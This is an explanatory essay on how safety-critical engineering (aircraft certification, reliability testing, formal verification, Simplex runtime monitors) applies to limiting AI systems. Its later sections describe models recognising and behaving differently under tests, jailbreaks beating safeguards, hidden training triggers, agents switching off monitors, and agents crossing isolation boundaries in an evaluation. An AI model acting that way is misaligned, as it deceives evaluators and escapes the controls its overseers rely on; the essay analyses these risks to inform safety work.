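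From 2015 to 2021, Byrnes was a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built things that could not be allowed to fail, including a sensor for a spacecraft that flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. Those engineers knew exactly what the sensor had to do and in what conditions, and they could calculate its performance from the tolerances of its parts. They designed their tests to produce plenty of measurements to compare with the calculations, because knowing only that the sensor had passed would not have revealed what the calculations had left out.

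Byrnes then imagines an AGI told to found a company and run it for decades, as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994 nobody could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud computing business, because no such business existed. The AGI would be worth having because it could invent things like that, so nobody could write a specification of its work comparable to the one for the sensor.

An operating envelope does not need to say what a system should do, however, just as a nuclear licence does not tell the company how to make money from electricity. Byrnes anticipates the objection that a specification need only list what the AGI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that an AGI that follows the letter of the list will find loopholes no matter how long the list is. If it can follow the spirit, "Don't do bad things" would work as well as 300 pages. Nobody knows how to ensure that an AGI follows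 either the letter or the spirit.

This reply is a strong objection to intrinsic controls but a weaker one to extrinsic controls, because limiting a power supply doesn't require interpreting the spirit or letter of a rule. Troynikov, responding to Byrnes, suggests limiting the computing power, electricity and other measurable resources an AGI uses. Engineers could also build a switch that cuts power to its data centre and has no network connection. The switch is far simpler than the AGI, so they could make it reliable without knowing exactly when they would want to use it.

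Resources are easy to measure but only loosely connected to harm. Better software does more with the same electricity, and cutting the power in one building does not stop a copy running in another. A £500 spending limit caps the owner's direct losses, but an agent needs only £10 to register a web address for a fraud. Limits on training compute are no better grounded. In *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complained that policymakers had settled on a threshold of 10^26 operations rather arbitrarily.

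Another reader pointed Byrnes to the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's methods, in which designers specify the unwanted outcomes and the states in which they could happen. For example, if lightning must not strike a machine, designers should keep the machine from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. Others argued for making narrower systems very reliable first. Byrnes said this was better than nothing, but compared it to testing cars only on a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour when people will eventually drive them fast in cold rain.

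Byrnes considers these careful engineering practices the bare minimum for a system that must work the first time in a new situation, and guesses that a useful specification would describe an AGI's motivation instead of its actions. Byrnes and Convergence Analysis disagree largely about what people will build. Convergence Analysis proposes building other systems instead of the AI Bezos, such as ones that find drugs or proofs, and showing that these are valuable enough to weaken the race towards AGI. Byrnes sees an enormous financial incentive to build the AI Bezos anyway. If Byrnes is right about that, limits suited to narrow systems will be sound but will not cover the systems that most need them.

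### Text and code whose harm depends on other people

Even with language models far short of AGI, whether an output is harmful can depend on information the model doesn't have. *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of a phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so the model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

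Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most of a would-be biological attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work. Filtering out falsehoods would not stop disinformation. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A program that looks for weaknesses in a network is also useful to both the network's owner and an intruder.

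One paper concludes that most defences against misuse belong where people use the output, as with email scanners that block known malicious links. A company that hosts a model can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which together reveal more than a single request does. The paper allows exceptions to this conclusion when the content is harmful in itself, such as sexual images of children.

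Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points but not their general rule. Some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or the setting, so developers have to choose case by case. The spread of agents supports Cullen somewhat, because an agent that writes the email, builds the page and sends the message has the context that Narayanan and Kapoor said the model lacked. An attacker can still divide the job between several models so that none has the full context.

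Supporters of capability limits also argue that a model unable to design a pathogen does not need to judge who is asking. But removing that ability also takes help away from vaccine researchers. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggests giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a full one. Someone then has to decide whom to trust, and the full model still needs its own limits.

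| Quantity | What a limit on it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physical outputs, such as speed or height | Direct physical effects, whatever model is in charge | Harmful combinations of permitted movements; harm that is not physical |
| Actions and permissions | Which systems and data the model can reach or change | What others do with the results; broad permissions such as running code |
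| Spending | The owner's direct financial loss | Cheap actions with large effects |
| Computing power and electricity | How much AI can run in one place and, roughly, how capable training makes it | More efficient software; copies elsewhere |
| Domain of use | The situations that developers have to analyse | Requests that only appear to belong to the domain; errors within it |
| Measured capabilities | What the model can do for any user or for its own ends | Abilities that tests miss; abilities that tools or further training add |
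| Content of text and code | Material that is harmful in itself | Ordinary material that people put to harmful use |

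## Demonstrating that the limits will hold

After choosing a limit, a developer has to show that it will hold. An aircraft manufacturer claims that the control law for its stall protection keeps the aircraft from stalling when everything works, and that dangerous failures, such as the system lowering the nose for no reason, will be rare enough. Simulations and test flights can largely establish the first claim, but no practical amount of testing can establish the second, so manufacturers also rely on other evidence, much of which AI developers lack.

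### Where "one in a billion" comes from

Aviation regulators set a stricter limit on how often a failure may happen if it could do more harm. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which advises manufacturers on the general safety rule for aircraft systems, uses these classes:

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
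| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The last figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted all of Concorde's systems together to cause less than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowed rate equally among them, which limited each to one per billion flight hours.

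The target is thus a rule of thumb, and the FAA keeps it because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe. It is also less extreme than it sounds, because a failure that just meets it has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years.

The rule also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and the FAA will not accept a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure does occur.

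### How manufacturers support the claim

For hardware, engineers work backwards from the catastrophe to the combinations of faults that could cause it. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour, the chance of losing it in any given hour is 1 in 100,000 squared, or 1 in 10 billion. A fault that nobody notices raises that chance because the second part then has many flights in which to fail. The FAA therefore wants manufacturers to eliminate hidden faults where practical. For those that remain, it generally accepts a chance of up to 1 in 1,000 that the fault is present at any time.

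Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the parts fail independently. The FAA asks for studies of what could disable several parts at once, such as a burst tyre, a fire, wiring that runs through the same area of the aircraft, or the same maintenance mistake on each part.

Manufacturers also make the parts different from one another. Airbus's flight control system has five computers, any one of which can run the control software, according to *The Airbus Flight Control System Architecture*. The primary and secondary computers use different processors, with chipsets from different manufacturers. Different teams wrote the software in different programming languages, and the secondary computers have simpler software that covers only the critical functions. Each computer also has one channel that calculates a command and another that checks it. If the two disagree, the computer switches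 itself off and another takes over. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that the system is designed this way because it must not send out wrong signals and must stay available.

Software, like a trained AI model, fails on particular inputs rather than through wear, so engineers cannot calculate its failure rate from the history of its parts. The FAA accepts that testing every state of a complicated system is impossible or impractical, so it looks at how carefully the manufacturer developed the software. The usual standard is DO-178C, published in 2011. Holloway notes in *Making the Implicit Explicit* that DO-178C's predecessor had been the main route to approval for airliner software for about two decades.

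The standard's objectives depend on the software's level, with A the most critical, and the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells applicants to satisfy every objective for that level. Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools, counts 71 objectives for level A and 62 for level C. The levels differ more in how many objectives someone independent of the developer has to check, which is 33 at level A and only 8 at level C.

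One objective sets how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Suppose a program lowers the nose only if the angle of attack is high, the flaps are up and a pilot is flying by hand. At level C, the tests only have to run every line. At level A, they must also show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself. That takes at least four tests, one with all three conditions true and three that each make a different condition false. Engineers learn little about a neural network from this measure, since a single input runs nearly all of its code whether or not the answer is right.

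Engineers then test the control laws in simulation, at many combinations of weight, speed and gust, and on a ground rig with real computers and hydraulics. Finally, test pilots fly the aircraft to its limits, often in manoeuvres that a special condition prescribes.

Some failures are tolerable only if the crew responds correctly. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a pilot's mistake, so it asks the manufacturer to verify that the crew will notice the problem and have time to act, and to change the design if the crew cannot do both reliably. The 2024 guidance also carries out Congress's instruction, given after the 737 MAX crashes, to document failures and assumed pilot response times clearly.

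### Why testing cannot reach the target

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each hour, independently of the other hours. The chance that it gets through *n* hours without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the tests found no failures, the highest failure rate still reasonably consistent with them is the one that would have produced such a clean record only 5% of the time:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n*

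After 3,000 hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 per hour. Lowering that bound to one in a billion would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight on one aircraft. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take a century, and the design would have to stay the same throughout.

Two papers examined the consequences for software in 1993. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. Engineers testing a single copy would wait over a million years on average to see one failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

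Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then looked for shortcuts, such as fixing each bug found and extrapolating from the improvement in the failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs. But the bugs that remain late in testing rarely cause failures, and finding the 23rd would take 340,000 years.

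Another possible shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take a majority vote of the outputs. Suppose each version fails on one run in a million, and the program runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, two of them will be wrong together about once in 100 million hours. If they tend to fail together, the rate could be as high as once in 100 hours. Showing that joint failures are rare enough takes as much testing as the original problem.

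Experiments suggest that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers write 27 versions of one program and ran each on a million inputs. Far more versions failed on the same inputs than independence would predict. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that some inputs are harder than others, so if one team's program mishandles an input, another's is more likely to mishandle it too, even if the teams never meet.

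Language models also seem to share errors. A 2025 study of more than 350 models found that on one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A developer who uses a second model to check the first therefore cannot multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong.

Littlewood and Strigini also asked how much confidence a clean record should give someone who starts with no opinion about the system. After *t₀* hours without a failure, they put the chance of a further *t* clean hours at:

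*t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)*

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half, and the chance of another million is about one in a thousand. Claiming better odds requires other good reasons to trust the system.

A steel reactor vessel that has held 125% of its design pressure will also hold its normal pressure, at least while it is new, because the strain grows steadily with the load. Software lacks this continuity. It may handle input values of 2,235 and 3,000 correctly and fail at 2,236, so passing a test under extra stress does not show that it is safe in ordinary use.

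### What engineers rely on instead

DO-178 concludes that no method examined for estimating the probability of errors left in finished software gave trustworthy results. It requires good practice instead, without attaching a failure rate to it. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this amounts to demanding a very low failure probability and then certifying aircraft by a method that cannot demonstrate it. A good process does not guarantee a good product either. If a method has succeeded on ten projects out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, their formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that it will succeed on the next.

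The record since then is better than one might expect from this argument. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to verify that the software met its requirements, even though verification relies mostly on code review, analysis and testing. They trace the software-related accidents to flaws in the requirements. In the 737 MAX, for example, Boeing had not properly addressed the hazard of a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor.

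Nobody could have demonstrated that record in advance, but it is a good reason to trust the next flight control program if that program resembles the previous ones and experienced people write it in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini recommend preserving that resemblance by making small changes to trusted designs, keeping them simple, and separating the safety functions from everything else. A new language model may differ from its predecessor in ways its developer did not choose, so the predecessor's good record is a weaker reason to trust it.

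Another approach is to require less of the software. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, companies could assume no better than one failure in 10,000 demands from safety software. By the 3 ÷ *n* formula, 30,000 tests without a failure support that figure. If the plant needs to be safer, it must have a separate protection that does not depend on the same software.

*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) revisited the pair's earlier work and reported that its main conclusion was still valid. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but doubts had shifted to whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that judged the answers was right. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for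 the Sizewell B plant.

### The same sum for an AI model

Suppose a developer gives a language model a million test prompts and finds no harmful answers. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 3 in a million. If people send the model a billion prompts a day, the test result is consistent with up to 3,000 harmful answers a day. To bring the bound down to one a day, the developer would need to run three billion test prompts without a harmful answer.

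Running 3 billion test prompts is possible, unlike 340,000 years of flying. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, and at one cent per prompt the tests would cost $30 million. Butler and Finelli allowed for such cases, calculating that a system that receives one input a month could be tested to their standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. An AI agent that works on a task for a whole day is harder to test this way. Even after 3,000 runs without a failure, which would take 3,000 days of computing, the agent could still fail at a rate of one in 1,000 tasks.

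The answers also have to be judged, and only another program can judge billions of them. If that program catches only half of the harmful answers, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles, and a million tests with no detected failures are consistent with up to 6,000 failures a day. The tests give no bound on any kind of harm the program cannot recognise.

### Why even that bound may not apply

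The formula assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will receive in use. Nuclear regulators say that no method exists to assign a failure probability to an AI component, and this assumption is a large part of the difficulty.

**The way a system is used can change after testing.** *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that completes a million test miles safely. Once people are used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the test miles would no longer represent real driving conditions. Users also find new uses for language models after release, such as connecting them to tools and writing software that calls them repeatedly. Tests of single answers do not cover what the resulting systems can do.

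**Attackers choose their inputs.** A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards might turn up by chance only once in a trillion ordinary conversations, but after someone posts it online, anyone can use it at will. OpenAI and outside testers spent months evaluating the model behind ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Someone who can tamper with a model's training may also be able to plant a hidden trigger that testers have no practical way to find.

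**Models recognise tests.** Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A language model could behave differently under test without being programmed to. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be from a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline.

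Some models also say they suspect they are being tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in about 13% of the conversations in an automated test, according to its system card, a report Anthropic published with the model in 2025. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, reported that Apollo Research had tested early versions and found no flagrant misbehaviour. But the model talked about being tested so often that Apollo did not consider the results much evidence either way and gave no formal assessment.

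A model that detects a test may still behave the same way outside it, but the developer can no longer assume so. Running more of the same tests does not help, because even three billion recognisable prompts would only give a very precise estimate of how the model behaves when it detects a test.

### The formal alternative

A proof can cover every input in a stated range, including those that nobody would think to test. Dalrymple and colleagues propose building AI safety on such proofs, an approach they call Guaranteed Safe AI. It has three parts:

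- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** checks that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

For an AI that controls an electricity grid, the world model would contain the physics of the power lines, the range of possible demand, and how often equipment breaks. The specification might limit the chance of a blackout to one in 1,000 per year. The verifier would have to show that the limit holds for every starting state and pattern of demand that the model allows. Without a world model, the verifier could only check whether the AI's output follows rules such as "never order more than 500 megawatts from this power station". It could not show whether following those rules prevents blackouts.

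The guarantee can be a strict proof, an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a limit that improves with more computing power. Supporters of such guarantees see a precedent in civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later helped bring the collapse rate below 0.4% per decade.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a British government research programme to develop the idea. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs the programme, and Dalrymple wrote the plan as programme director. Under the plan, advanced AI would help experts write the world model and specification, then search for a proof that a particular controller meets the specification within that model. People would audit the world model. A small, formally verified program would check the proof, so nobody would have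 to trust the AI that wrote it. An AI system would run only within the limits the proof covers.

The plan proposes trying this approach on grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. Dalrymple does not expect the approach to match unrestricted AI soon. He suggests that countries might agree to use powerful AI only in this way if the approach took less than 15 years to develop and offered more than 5% of unrestricted AI's economic value in the meantime.

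### What people have verified so far

The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Its original version looked up its advice in a table of about two gigabytes, too large for some aircraft computers. Researchers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks, each with 300 internal units. Each network uses measurements such as the other aircraft's distance, direction and speed to choose between "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

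In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, a program that could prove statements about these networks. Each unit either passes on a value or outputs zero, so a network of 300 units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Reluplex rules out large groups of them together. It proved that certain networks never select "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within stated ranges of distance and speed. It also found inputs that broke other expected properties. The researchers showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow extremely fast with network size.

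Those proofs concern the advice, not whether the aircraft collide. In 2019, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer added a simple world model that limits how sharply the aircraft can accelerate or turn. They proved that, within those limits, networks inspired by ACAS X, the wider family of systems, would keep two aircraft from colliding. When they relaxed the limits, they found potentially unsafe encounters. Their study is a small working example of what Guaranteed Safe AI proposes, and it shows how much the guarantee depends on the model's assumptions.

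Verification programs have since become much faster and now settle most of the standard ACAS Xu questions within a couple of minutes. They have also handled image-recognition networks with more than 100 million internal numbers, but only for modest claims, such as that tiny changes to a few pixels will not change the answer. In 2024, researchers proved how accurately some tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models, could pick the largest of a few numbers.

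AI has made more progress in proving things about ordinary software. In a 2025 test with over 12,000 formal specifications, language models wrote programs with correct proofs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny but only 27% in Lean, two programming languages that support machine-checked proofs. In February 2026, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, described how the AI model Claude had translated a widely used compression library into Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

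AI systems now also write long machine-checked proofs in mathematics, so finding a proof may no longer be the hardest part of the plan. The specification for compression fits on one line, but nobody has written a comparable one for "does not help anyone make a weapon" or proved anything of that kind about a large language model.

### Doubts about world models

In a 2024 essay on the limits of formal verification, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can describe the physical world accurately enough for a proof to guarantee much about it. Proving that an AI's action will not harm a person would require a reliable model of the human body and detailed measurements of that person. Dickson did not expect better AI to solve this soon, because much of the missing information has to be collected from the world.

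Littlewood and Strigini had made a similar point about software in 1993, writing that a proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, and that the description may be wrong. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard later showed that this can happen even with arithmetic. The proofs for some neural networks assumed exact numbers, but computers round them, and the pair found images that broke the proven guarantees.

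Dalrymple and colleagues accept that any guarantee is relative to the world model. They want the model to cover only effects that matter to the specification, and to err on the side of caution. A collision-avoidance model need not predict what the other pilot will do if it allows for every turn the other aircraft can make. They would also use several models together where experts disagree, and represent some unknowns as ranges instead of assigning made-up probabilities. They admit that terms such as "harm" are hard to formalise, and suggest definitions for particular settings.

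These replies are convincing for aircraft, whose possible movements engineers can bound. They are weaker for an AI that talks to people, because a model of readers that allowed for everything they might do with an answer would rule out nearly every answer. Caution also helps only with uncertainties that somebody has included in the model. At Fukushima, a correct proof that the plant could survive any tsunami up to 6 metres would not have helped against one of 14 metres.

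In a related criticism, Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of critical systems into eight steps and find that Guaranteed Safe AI explicitly covers only three: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements, and verifying the system against them. It leaves out searching for hazards, checking that the requirements deal with all of them, and making the overall argument that the system is safe. They consider these steps the most difficult and the most likely to go wrong.

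## Enforcing the limits while the system runs

A developer who cannot prove in advance that a model will stay within its limits can still add a runtime monitor, a separate mechanism that checks the system in use and blocks it or takes over before it crosses a limit. Reactors and airliners already have such mechanisms to guard against human mistakes. A reactor's high-pressure trip works whatever the operators are doing, and an Airbus in normal law will not stall however hard the pilot pulls back on the stick. Engineers have a better chance of verifying the monitor than the whole system because detecting danger in time and having a safe response ready is a smaller job than flying the aircraft or running the plant.

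### The Simplex design

The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which was about 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it. It has two controllers. The advanced controller does the job well, but nobody has fully verified it, and it may be a neural network. The baseline controller is cruder, but engineers have certified that it keeps the system within a safe region. A monitor and switch, which must also be trustworthy, transfer control to the baseline controller when necessary.

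A system can be in the safe region and still be about to leave it with no way to stop. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit anything yet but is going to. Designers therefore mark out a smaller recovery region, which *Certified Control* (2021) defines as the states from which the simple controller can always regain control without leaving the safe region. The switch has to act before the system leaves the recovery region.

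The safety argument does not depend on how the advanced controller works. *S3A* (2012) put the baseline controller and the switch on a separate chip so that the plant would stay safe even if malware had infected the main computer. Hobbs and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, engineers do not have to repeat the verification each time they change the advanced controller. That would suit AI developers, who replace their models often and cannot easily tell what retraining has changed. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the advanced controller, and see the monitor as adding to that confidence.

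The baseline controller does not always need to be verified in advance either. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a variant in which the monitor checks the fallback plan while the system runs. The system may take its next step only if a plan for reaching safety afterwards has passed the check. If the next plan fails, the system follows the last one that passed. In one case study, this method provably kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

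In 2017 the standards body ASTM published F3269, the first standard for this kind of protection on drones, and a 2021 revision allowed for designs that adjust commands gradually instead of switching. The standard allows several fallbacks on one aircraft, and these can conflict, for example when a drone is about to hit the ground and enter a no-fly zone. One experimental design deals with the worst danger first, as a pilot would, and may enter the zone while avoiding the ground. A single monitor that handles both dangers together might find a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more to develop.

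### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The best-known system of this kind in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has had on its F-16s since late 2014. Its untrusted controller is the human pilot. Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted, or unconscious after a hard turn has drained the blood from their heads. Auto GCAS continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to come within a buffer distance of the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.

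In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The student's F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor, in another F-16, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's page *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, while the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither page is dated, and the difference may only reflect when each count was last updated. Both organisations helped develop the system, and each count depends on someone judging, case by case, that the pilot would not have recovered alone. Even so, this is clearer evidence than exists for airliner envelope protection, because Auto GCAS is meant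 to act only when a crash is moments away.

Engineers had also tested it heavily before it entered service. One test programme included 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Auto GCAS exists to prevent collisions, but its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre. It also must not act if a system it relies on has failed, because with a faulty navigation unit it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot can interrupt it, choose a smaller buffer for low flying, or switch it off.

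That order reflects how pilots would react to false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them unprotected. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

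A developer has no reason to let an untrusted AI agent switch off its own monitor, so this part of the design should not carry over. The people who depend on the agent's work may still remove a monitor that interrupts it too often. If a monitor wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, it will interrupt an agent that takes 5,000 actions a day about 50 times.

### When the monitor has to act

Suppose a vehicle is heading for a wall at 20 metres a second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The distance it needs to stop is:

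*speed² ÷ (2 × braking) = 400 ÷ 10 = 40 metres*

If half a second passes between the monitor's measurement and the brakes taking hold, the vehicle covers another 10 metres. The monitor therefore has to act at 50 metres, plus a margin for errors in measuring speed and distance.

That figure depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Situation | Distance at which the monitor must act, before any margin |
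|---|---|
| 20 m/s, half a second's delay | 50 metres |
| The same, but the untrusted controller accelerates at 3 m/s² during the delay | 57 metres |
| The same as the first, but a wet road halves the braking | 90 metres |
| 40 m/s on a dry road, half a second's delay | 180 metres |

The second row matters for any untrusted controller, because the monitor has to allow for the worst command the controller could give before the fallback takes over. The third row shows the effect of a wrong assumption. If the monitor acts at 50 metres on the wet road because its calculation assumes a dry one, the vehicle hits the wall at about 14 metres a second.

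### From a switching rule to a barrier function

The same rule can be written as one number, usually called *h*, that measures how much room is left:

*h = distance − speed × delay − speed² ÷ (2 × braking) − margin*

As long as *h* is zero or more, the vehicle can still stop in time. A simple monitor waits until *h* reaches zero and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function leads to a smoother response by also limiting how fast *h* may fall:

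*rate at which h falls ≤ k × h*

Here *k* is a constant the designer chooses. The rule allows *h* to fall quickly when there is plenty of room, more slowly as it nears zero, and not at all once it reaches zero. Strictly, *h* is a control barrier function only if the brakes can always satisfy this rule while *h* is zero or more.

With *k* at 0.5 per second, *h* may fall by at most 20 metres a second when it is 40 metres. A vehicle moving at a steady 20 metres a second reduces *h* at exactly that rate, so the system first has to slow it when *h* is 40 metres and the distance to the wall is 90 metres plus the margin. The system brakes gently at that point, whereas the simple monitor would brake fully at 50 metres plus the margin. In the usual form of the method, the computer picks the command that is closest to the main controller's command and still obeys the rule.

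Like the 50 metres, a reactor's high-pressure trip setting leaves room for instrument errors and delay before the safety limit. The setting stays fixed because analysts worked out beforehand how fast the pressure could rise in the accidents they considered, whereas the vehicle's monitor recalculates its threshold as the speed changes. A trip also shuts the reactor down completely, while a barrier function returns control as soon as there is room, much as Airbus envelope protection does.

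In September 2024, test pilots tried a version of this on a modified F-16, as Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report. Their system blends the pilot's commands with those of a safe manoeuvre, a level turn back the way the aircraft came. The safe manoeuvre's share of control is:

*share = e^(−β × h)*

The share is 100% when no room is left and close to zero when there is plenty, and the constant *β* sets how quickly it changes. Over five flights, the pilots tried to exceed limits on altitude, position and load factor. The system passed all 14 test scenarios.

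The system did not keep the aircraft exactly within every limit. The load factor briefly exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the designers' model assumed. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when a pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor. In some tests it lost speed rapidly, and the team suggests adding limits on angle of attack and pitch. The mathematical guarantee covers only the specified limits, and only for an aircraft that behaves like the model, which ignores wind.

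### The monitor has to understand the hazard

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make the general case for guarding AI this way in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. People can rely on critical systems because engineers understand almost completely what they do and why, but nobody understands a trained model that well. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore trust the model as little as possible and base the safety argument on guards that engineers build and verify by conventional methods.

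The guard works only if it has accurate information about whatever makes an action dangerous. This is easy for a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace, because ordinary navigation equipment gives its position and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. A self-driving car is much harder to guard because recognising pedestrians takes machine learning. If the guard uses the car's own list of nearby objects, it will miss any pedestrian the car misses.

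In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. At about 19 metres a second, the car was then more than 100 metres away, twice the distance in the braking example. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and never correctly predicted her path. Even a perfectly verified guard would not have braked if it relied on those predictions.

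*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) observes that if a guard needs AI to make the switching decision, assuring the guard becomes at least as difficult as assuring the function it protects. A guard without machine learning can be verified but may be crude. For example, radar and an emergency brake can stop a car for an obstacle ahead, but many of the 37 accident categories in a study cited by Bloomfield and Rushby involve something else.

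They propose using several different layers and being careful about what each one proves. Nuclear plants have a control system for everyday running, a limitation system that acts when the plant drifts from normal operation, and a fully assured shutdown system. A car could similarly have its main AI, a second AI dedicated to safety, and a conventional emergency brake. Suppose the main AI identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. The emergency brake cannot tell what the object is and would stop the car hard. The second AI might detect an unknown obstruction early enough to change lanes.

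The same hard situation may defeat both AI layers, as it may defeat separately written programs, so Bloomfield and Rushby do not multiply the layers' failure rates. They rely on the second AI only to make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate. The argument that the car is safe depends on the brake, so it covers only the hazards the brake can detect.

The idea remains current for machines that move. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still builds its runtime protection on Simplex.

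### Guarding a software agent

A conventional guard can check anything about a software agent that a computer records exactly, such as which folders it may write to, which addresses it contacts and how much it has spent. These checks are extrinsic controls and, like the drone's airspace limits, require no understanding of the agent's purpose.

Even a budget needs a trip setting below the limit. Suppose a company caps an agent's cloud-computing bill at £1,000. The agent can run up to 100 machines at £2 an hour each, and the billing records are two hours out of date. Up to £400 of spending may therefore be missing from the recorded bill, so the monitor must start shutting down the machines when that bill reaches £600, or slightly earlier because shutting them down takes time.

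Isolation is also simple to specify, but it protects people only if it holds in practice. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents crossed their boundaries during an OpenAI evaluation, according to the independent evaluator METR.

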